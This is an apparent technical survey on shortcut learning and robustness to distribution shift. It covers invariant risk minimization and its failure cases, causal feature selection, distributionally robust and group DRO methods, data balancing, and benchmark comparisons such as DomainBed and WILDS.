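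For example, a model that infers a film's star rating from the text of a review should give the same answer if the comedy actor "Adam Sandler" becomes the romance actor "Hugh Grant". Nobody can observe the same review in both versions, and writing the second version automatically is difficult. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant model must satisfy on ordinary data in which someone has recorded $Z$:

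- If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion does, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label: $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links $Z$ to the label, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ overall: $f(X) \perp Z$.

A developer can add a penalty to the training loss for violating the appropriate condition, but penalizing the wrong one can make the model less accurate. Suppose 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings. A model that makes no mistakes will predict a good rating twice as often for comedies as for horror films, so it satisfies the first condition but violates the second. Penalizing it for violating the second condition would push it toward making mistakes.

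The way examples are selected can also create a correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent, genre will predict the rating without any causal link between them. When selection creates the correlation, Veitch and colleagues recommend the first condition even if the text causes the label, provided that the correlation with $Z$ is purely spurious.

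They also prove that, in the anticausal case, the invariant model with the lowest training loss still has the lowest loss of any invariant model after certain distribution shifts. These shifts change only the non-causal link between $Z$ and the label, leaving the causal graph and the overall frequency of each label the same. The result needs further assumptions in the causal case. A model can also satisfy the observable condition without being invariant, because the condition only constrains averages over many examples, while invariance must hold for each one. The method also can't address a shortcut that nobody has recorded.

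### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that needs only data divided into environments, not a causal graph or a list of suspected features. They point out that standard practice discards these divisions. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns them into an answer. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once:

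$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If $\Phi$ retains information about a cow's surroundings, the best weight for "grass" will differ between a country where 80% of cows stand on grass and one where 90% do, so no single $w$ can satisfy the constraint.

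This problem has two levels, because checking any $\Phi$ means solving another minimization in each environment. Simply penalizing the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment fails, because the penalty jumps at the point where a spurious feature disappears. As $\Phi$ scales the feature down towards zero, the best classifier scales up the weight on that feature to compensate.

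Arjovsky and colleagues instead let $\Phi$ produce the final score and fix $w$ at the number 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, changing it slightly doesn't lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero. The practical version penalizes that derivative:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

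With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance.

Their main test used coloured digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels were wrong, so shape matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matched it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM favours colour because a rule based on it averages 85% accuracy in training, compared with 75% for shape.

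A simplified calculation shows how the penalty can reverse this preference. Let labels, shapes and colours be +1 or −1, let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\text{score} - y)^2$, and let the score be $c$ times one feature. The derivative is $c(c - m)$, where $m$ is the average product of the feature and the label. For shape, $m$ is 0.5 in both environments, so $c = 0.5$ makes both derivatives zero. For colour, $m$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so only $c = 0$ makes both derivatives zero. At $c = 0.7$, colour has a summed loss of 0.51 and a penalty term of $0.0098\lambda$, while shape at $c = 0.5$ has a summed loss of 0.75 and no penalty. Shape therefore has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

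| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a network that received no colour information, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. This result depends on a suitable choice of environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to another set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. In one, each label had a fixed colour within each of four environments. In the other, two environments had opposite 60:40 mixtures of colours. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, although training on greyscale digits worked perfectly.

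### Too few environments

Real images have many spurious features, unlike the coloured digits, which have one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to find the best invariant rule only if there are more than $d_e$ training environments.

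With too few environments, several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose grass and bright light both accompany cows. In one country, the average grass score for cows is 3 and the average light score is 1, and in another country they are 1 and 3. For camels, the scores have the same size and the opposite sign. Each feature's relation to the label varies, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries, so IRM does not reject it. Using the sum also lowers the training loss, so IRM selects it over a rule based only on the animal. A third country with averages of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there. But a photograph may have hundreds of such features, and few datasets have that many environments.

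In the nonlinear case, adding environments may not help unless they cover nearly all the conditions the model will be used in. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so it looks almost perfectly invariant. But the rule's accuracy can be close to zero in a new environment that is far enough from the training environments and reverses the spurious correlations.

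This proves that the IRM objective doesn't rule out such a solution, but not that gradient descent would find it. The construction is rather contrived, since the rule has to change how it predicts at the edge of the training data, but the objection is still serious because IRM was meant for environments unlike those in training. If the training environments did cover all the relevant conditions, Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect ERM to do about as well as IRM. They extend their results to several proposed successors to IRM.

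### A zero penalty without invariance

Even with one spurious feature and unlimited data, the practical penalty can accept a rule that the two-level objective would reject. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) changes the numbers in the coloured-digit problem and reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape now predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The first two rows of the table give each rule's score for the class that shape indicates, where 1 means complete confidence.

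| | ERM | Two-level IRM | Practical IRM, zero penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when colour agrees with shape | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Score when colour disagrees | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in the two training environments | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical version relied on colour more than ERM did. In the first training environment, the ideal scores are 0.95 when the features agree and 0.38 when they don't. The learned rule is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. Multiplying both scores by the same number can't fix both errors, and at $w = 1$ their effects on the derivative cancel exactly. They also cancel in the second environment, so the penalty is zero in both. The two-level objective rules out this solution because an unrestricted classifier could adjust the two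 scores separately.

All three rules choose a class by shape, so each would be right 90% of the time in the test, but their confidence would be wrong. The example still undermines the claim that a small penalty indicates invariance, and Kamath and colleagues prove that the problem can persist with infinitely many training environments. With the original numbers (75%, 90% and 80%), the practical version does find the rule based on shape. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is very sensitive to random variation in a finite sample, which can make an invariant rule look as if it varies.

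### Do causal features transfer better in practice?

Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent can adapt to a wide enough class of distribution shifts only if it has learned a causal model of its environment. But most models encounter only a few shifts, and when those are mild, discarding every non-causal feature can reduce accuracy.

In the blood pressure example, predicting from salt alone gives a mean squared error of 1, and adding the monitor reading lowers it to 0.5. If a new monitor reads too high by $b$, the error of the rule that uses the reading rises to $0.5 + b^2/4$. That rule is still better until $b$ reaches about 1.4 (1.4 standard deviations of the monitor's ordinary noise). Its error keeps growing without limit as $b$ increases, while the error of the salt rule stays at 1.

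Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested which situation is more common in 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, income, voting and other subjects. Some of the environments were different groups of people. They used published research and medical advice to sort each task's features by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, four of the 25 features, such as education and former smoking, were clearly causes. Another 13, such as obesity, were arguably causes, and six, such as high blood pressure, were effects.

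In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margins of error, in both the original environments and new ones. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between the two than that of models that used only clear causes. Those models had a smaller drop in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they always gave the most common answer.

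Features that are effects of the outcome should be the least stable, and models that used them alone sometimes did extremely badly in new environments. Yet in all five tasks that had such features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. On the eight tasks with enough environments, IRM and four related methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the features that were clearly or arguably causes. Invariant causal prediction, which has the same aim, identified causes in only one of six tasks.

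This is strong evidence against dropping non-causal features from such datasets, but weaker evidence against the theory, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. The theory's guarantee holds only if the features include all the direct causes, and four facts about a person are clearly not all the causes of diabetes. The broader selection is a fairer test, and in 15 of the 16 tasks accuracy dropped about as much with it as with all the features. The mechanisms may also vary between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

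Another explanation is that ordinary training does well on tabular data because most of the features are causes of the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tested this on artificial data with 50 features, varying how many were causes and how many effects. Ordinary methods held up even when many of the features were effects, although no method was best in every setting. So the direction of causation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation, that if environments differ mainly in how common each kind of person is, the best rule in one is also the best in the others, and a model with more features can come closer to it.

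Some researchers still report benefits from causal information. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes choosing predictors by their causal relation to the outcome as a way to make clinical prediction models more general. But one such strategy keeps only causes, while another also keeps effects. In *CAFE* (2026), a system that used an approximate causal graph to construct new features kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when tested in other American states or a later year. A method that used only correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three tests. This doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because *CAFE* used the graph as a guide and did not restrict the model to causes.

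Causal knowledge should matter more when the shift is large. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths, the task in which one model learned the asthma rule, as a promising case. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression and adds a way to use incomplete knowledge. In its example, a hospital wants to predict skin cancer in a new population. The hospital knows that one group of symptoms looks different there but is unsure whether another does. One candidate model therefore uses only the causes of skin cancer, and a second also uses the symptoms the hospital is unsure about.

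The hospital can train both candidates on the old data and use a few labelled patients from the new population to choose between them or combine them. With enough old data and a limited shift in the inputs, the number of new patients needed is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the next best in the new population. Large shifts tend to widen this gap, so fewer patients are needed. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably do much better. If the gap is very small, a few patients won't reveal which candidate is better, but choosing the wrong one then costs little.

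## Does training for the worst case prevent shortcuts?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to keep its loss low in the worst conditions it might meet, whereas invariant risk minimization is meant to find a single rule that is the best possible in every environment. A model that relies on a shortcut has a high loss wherever the shortcut fails, so training for the worst case should discourage shortcuts. How well this works depends mostly on which conditions the developers allow for.

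### Sets of possible distributions

Where ERM uses only the training distribution, DRO minimizes the largest average loss over a whole set of distributions, called the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

It helps to imagine an adversary who looks at the model and then picks the worst distribution in the set. Developers usually build the set around the training distribution in one of these ways:

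- *Divergence.* The adversary multiplies each example's weight by a factor $r$. The factors must average 1, and the average of $f(r)$ must stay below a limit $\delta$. Choosing $f(r) = r \log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence.
- *Worst fraction.* The adversary picks the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss, and training minimizes their average loss. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
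- *Transport distance.* The adversary changes the examples themselves, and larger changes use up more of a fixed budget. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another.

Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have a loss of 2.1, for an average of 0.5. With a $\chi^2$ limit of 1, the adversary can halve the weight of the easy examples and triple that of the hard ones, which raises the weighted average to 1.3. If the objective is instead the average loss over the worst 20% of examples, only the two hard examples count and the loss is 2.1.

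*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) made both of these sets practical for large datasets, with algorithms 9 to 36 times as efficient as methods that process all the data at every step. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) used a transport set to protect networks against tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs. This is less useful against a background shortcut, because replacing a lake with a forest changes most of a picture's pixels, and a transport set large enough to allow that would also let the adversary change the bird itself. Waterbirds on land are already in the training data, so reweighting is enough to emphasize them.

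### Why a broad set may return the ordinary solution

A divergence set lets the adversary put extra weight on any examples, including blurred or mislabelled ones that share only a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such a set can lead to overly pessimistic models, trained for distributions that will never occur.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem with using divergence sets for classification. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. How much damage this does depends on the error rate $R$ and not on which examples the model gets wrong. For a $\chi^2$ set with a small enough $\delta$, the worst-case error is

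$$R + \sqrt{\delta R (1-R)}$$

When $\delta = 0.25$, the background rule for Waterbirds, which is wrong on 5% of the training images, has a worst-case error of 16%. A rule that uses only the bird and is wrong on 10% of every group has a worst-case error of 25%. DRO therefore selects the background rule, as ERM does. The adversary can pick different examples for each model, so against the bird rule it picks the birds that rule misclassifies.

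Hu and colleagues prove related results for the smoother losses used to train networks, such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data, any point where DRO training settles is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. A steeper loss gives more weight to badly misclassified examples, which makes the model sensitive to outliers.

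These results don't rule out some benefit in real networks. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with training on the worst fraction of examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 64.4% on CelebA, the portraits in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour. But average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a worse result on data from WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts, where an objective that emphasized the highest losses without using groups reached 89.9% accuracy on average but only 18.5% on the worst group.

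Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the adversary. The developers sort the examples into groups, and the adversary may change only how common each group is. On census records, with the two classes as groups, the worst-case error was 30.4% for both ERM and ungrouped DRO, and 19.1% for DRO with groups. Ordinary error, however, rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimizes

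$$\max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. For Waterbirds the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The model needs no group labels once training is over.

Switching all the weight to the current worst group at every step can make training unstable. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and shifts it gradually:

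$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The update multiplies their weights by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.29 and 0.71. In the next step on the model's parameters, the second group counts about two and a half times as much as the first. If the losses stayed the same, a second weight update would give 0.14 and 0.86. As the model improves on the second group, the shift slows down.

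This didn't work reliably at first. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under three training regimes.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example. When every loss is close to zero, the average and maximum losses are too, so the same networks nearly minimize both objectives. The remaining test errors came from overfitting the worst group. Group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, but nothing on CelebA.

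Strong regularization limits how closely a network can fit the training data, for example by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The network then can't memorize every example, so it has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others. On Waterbirds, with a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual one, ERM fit the minority poorly, with a training accuracy of 35.7% on the worst group, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Regularization therefore increased ERM's reliance on the shortcut but reduced group DRO's.

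Small groups are still easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative fixes the weights in advance so that all groups count equally. After a wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where negation is the shortcut, fixed weights scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal weights can overemphasize a rare group that is already easy to fit, whereas group DRO lowers a group's weight relative to the others once its loss is low.

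Group DRO can greatly reduce reliance on a known shortcut, although the refitting experiments suggest that it does so mainly by finding better weights for the last layer. It does not protect against shortcuts that were not used to define the groups.

### Guessing the groups

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. Several methods try to infer the minority groups from the mistakes of a model that has taken the shortcut. Liu and colleagues' version, Just Train Twice (JTT), is the simplest:

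1. Train a network with ERM for a limited time.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on the same data, with each of those examples repeated many times.

JTT assumes that the early network relies on the shortcut and so makes most of its mistakes on groups where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, its mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

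The mistakes were less specific than assumed. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that over half were waterbirds on water, which the background rule gets right. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being rare overall. Leaving the waterbirds on water out of the repeated set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, but replacing every repeated image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore works largely by changing the proportions of the groups and classes, not by finding especially informative images.

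JTT resembles training on the worst fraction, except that its list of hard examples stays fixed. When Liu and colleagues updated the list every 10 epochs (passes through the data), worst-group accuracy was only 77.1%. With the worst-fraction objective, the share of waterbirds on land among the emphasized images varied between 1% and 10% during training, whereas with JTT it stayed at 19%.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at once and make one of them rely on the shortcut deliberately. Its loss multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the right answer and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If $q$ is 0.5, an example with $p = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its gradient and one with $p = 0.01$ keeps 10%. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy. The other network weights each example by

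$$\frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\text{other}}}$$

so an example on which the biased network has a loss of 3 and the other has a loss of 1 gets a weight of 0.75.

This requires the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this on coloured digits in which colour and digit matched 99% of the time. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on balanced test images, but one trained to recognize the colour scored almost 100%, so only the easier feature acted as a shortcut. Their method raised digit accuracy to 74.0%, slightly above the 71.3% that group DRO reached with group labels. The gain disappeared when they trained the biased network with an ordinary loss, probably because that network had partly learned the digits too.

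In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) use a trained model to divide the data into environments. They keep the model fixed and search for the division that makes IRM's penalty as large as possible. If the model uses only the background, then in the ideal division one environment contains the images whose bird and background match, and the other contains the rest. Creager and colleagues then train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%.

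On the coloured digits used to test IRM, the inferred environments gave slightly higher test accuracy than the original ones (68.4% against 65.5%). But this success depended on 25% of the labels being wrong, which made colour a better predictor than shape. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels below 10%, ERM learned to use shape and did well, while their method failed. The search for environments had started from a model that used shape, so it produced environments that discouraged using shape.

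The main risk of inferring groups from a model's behaviour is that wrong labels and difficult images also cause mistakes, and a method that treats mistakes as evidence of a shortcut can't distinguish between these causes. Like slice discovery, such a method also needs examples on which the shortcut fails.

### How far does simple balancing get?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with balancing the data. One baseline discards random examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Another draws examples so that each class appears equally often, which needs no group labels. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

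| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Balanced classes | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing the classes matched or beat JTT on all four datasets, within the margins of error. Cutting the groups to equal size did about as well as group DRO on three of them, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39. ERM scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings, so much of the apparent advantage of special methods on that dataset may have come from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline.

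Discarding 95% of the images to make the groups equal in size can help because it changes which examples determine the boundary. Repeating or reweighting examples has little effect once a network fits them all, for the same reason that exact copies don't change the max-margin classifier. Without strong regularization, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average, while equal-sized groups lost only 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing in this way can help a max-margin classifier when extreme feature values are fairly common. The networks had also learned a great deal from pretraining, so a few hundred images may have been enough to adapt them.

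MultiNLI is the exception. Few of its sentence pairs contain negation, so a model must learn much more than that shortcut to do well, and making the groups equal in size would leave only about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO can correct a mild shortcut like this one without discarding so much data. Results on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to results on another, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found more generally in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024).

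### Group labels in the choice of settings

JTT and similar methods train the network without group labels but use them to choose settings such as the length of training. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this by choosing the settings for average accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each way of choosing.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average → by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average → by worst group |
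|---|---|---|
| Worst fraction (CVaR) | 62.0% → 75.9% | 36.1% → 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% → 78.0% | 24.4% → 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% → 86.7% | 40.6% → 81.1% |

Most of the benefit disappears without the labels. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell to 54.4% for JTT and 57.9% for ERM, the method JTT was meant to improve. Balancing the classes still gave 63.1%.

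A small number of labels can be enough. JTT did as well on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images as with the full set, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half that many. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found in a small simulation that choosing settings by worst-group loss becomes unreliable when validation data are scarce, and that using overall loss is then often safer. Having to suspect the shortcut in advance is still a larger burden than labelling, and describing a method as needing "no group labels in training" obscures this requirement.

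Newer methods often rely on group information too. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that every method it compared used group information to select the final model. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a setting without group labels at training time, but it uses group labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data, partly to train a model that predicts the groups.

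*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses no group labels. It groups the validation examples by their true class and by the prediction of a deliberately biased model, then averages the accuracies of these groups. For example, a waterbird that the biased model classifies as a landbird counts as a waterbird on land. The method again assumes that the biased model has learned the shortcut and little else.

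### Worst-case training for language models

Developers of language models use worst-case training mostly to balance subjects and levels of difficulty. DoReMi (2023) chooses the proportions of pretraining data that come from domains such as web pages, books and code. It uses group DRO, but replaces each domain's loss with its excess over the loss of a reference model. If a model's loss is 4.0 on poetry and 1.5 on code, and the reference model's losses are 3.9 and 1.0, code gets more weight because the model has more left to learn there. Minimax regret, a criterion for training agents, also compares performance with an achievable level.

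*DomainPilot* (2026) argues that DoReMi triples the computation required and was demonstrated on only 30 billion tokens (word fragments), far fewer than commercial pretraining uses. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that learning the weights directly can make them oscillate. *GRAPE* (2025) also adjusts weights for the tasks the model should learn, giving priority to those that improve most slowly.

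In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. In three Qwen3 models, giving more weight to groups with high losses raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. The method doesn't target shortcuts, however, because a problem that the model gets right by using a shortcut counts as easy.

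Other work is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' original use. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups training sentences by the demographic terms they contain, to reduce bias in language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with a modified group DRO that emphasizes only groups with persistently high losses. This method lowered the validation loss on all nine groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by an average of 34.4% compared with standard group DRO. The groups were categories in a labelling task, so the lower losses aren't evidence that the model stopped using a particular shortcut.

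Worst-case methods can also train on human preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It adds Wasserstein and KL uncertainty sets to account for users whose preferences differ from those in the data, and reports substantially better results when preferences shift this way. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) instead addresses errors in people's rankings of several answers.

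*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong and that robustness covers only the shifts in the uncertainty set. For example, preparing a model for users from other regions won't stop it from padding its answers if people everywhere tend to prefer longer ones.

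## Do the proposed remedies beat ordinary training?

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the datasets and the baseline, and decide how much to tune each method. Comparisons that give every method the same data and amount of tuning have mostly been less favourable to the new methods.

### DomainBed

Many of these comparisons concern domain generalization, which means training on several environments and testing on one the model has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for it with seven image datasets. Two contain coloured or rotated handwritten digits, one contains camera-trap pictures, one contains photographs from several collections, and three mix photographs with drawings and other styles.

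Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group DRO, which treated each environment as a group. Several of the others push the network's features to have the same distribution in every environment. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences in the features' averages and covariances. For each algorithm and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

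With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets. The best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst, group DRO, averaged 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the best published results for four datasets, and ERM beat them on all four, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, for example. They attribute ERM's results to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and point out that rival methods might improve with the same techniques.

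### The choice of validation data

Picking one of the 20 networks requires validation data, and in domain generalization the developer has none from the test environment. DomainBed includes three ways to pick the network. The first holds back some examples from every training environment. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and measures accuracy on it. The third, called an oracle, uses examples from the test environment. This would be cheating in a real comparison, but it shows how well an algorithm could do with better settings.

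| Validation data | ERM, all datasets | Best algorithm, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One environment left out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's large advantage on coloured digits appears only with the oracle. As in IRM's original test, shape is right 75% of the time and colour is right 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the environment. When the third environment is used for testing, colour is right for 85% of the validation examples from the other two, so the first rule selects a network that will fail. When the first or second is used for testing, the training data include the third, where colour is usually wrong, so colour is nearly useless on average. A network that used colour when tested on the third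 environment and shape when tested on the other two would average about 53%, close to what both algorithms scored.

Leaving out an environment doesn't help here, because each trial network then trains on only one, so IRM can't compare environments. In each environment, colour or its reverse predicts the label better than shape does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings, since that choice also depends on assumptions about how the test environment will differ.

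### Shifts that occur in practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question some of their own datasets, because a developer who wanted to classify cartoons could collect a few labelled ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, such as new hospitals, cameras or users.

A lower score in a new environment may only mean that the task is harder there. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to detect where wheat grows densely. To test for this effect, Koh and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture that included images from the test regions. It scored 63.3% on those regions, while a detector trained only on other regions scored 49.6%, so the regions' difficulty could not explain the gap.

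The table gives results for four of the ten datasets. The camera-trap row uses an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the other rows use accuracy.

| Test | ERM without the shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Animals, new camera traps | 47.0% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Land use in later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
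| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2% (average) | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

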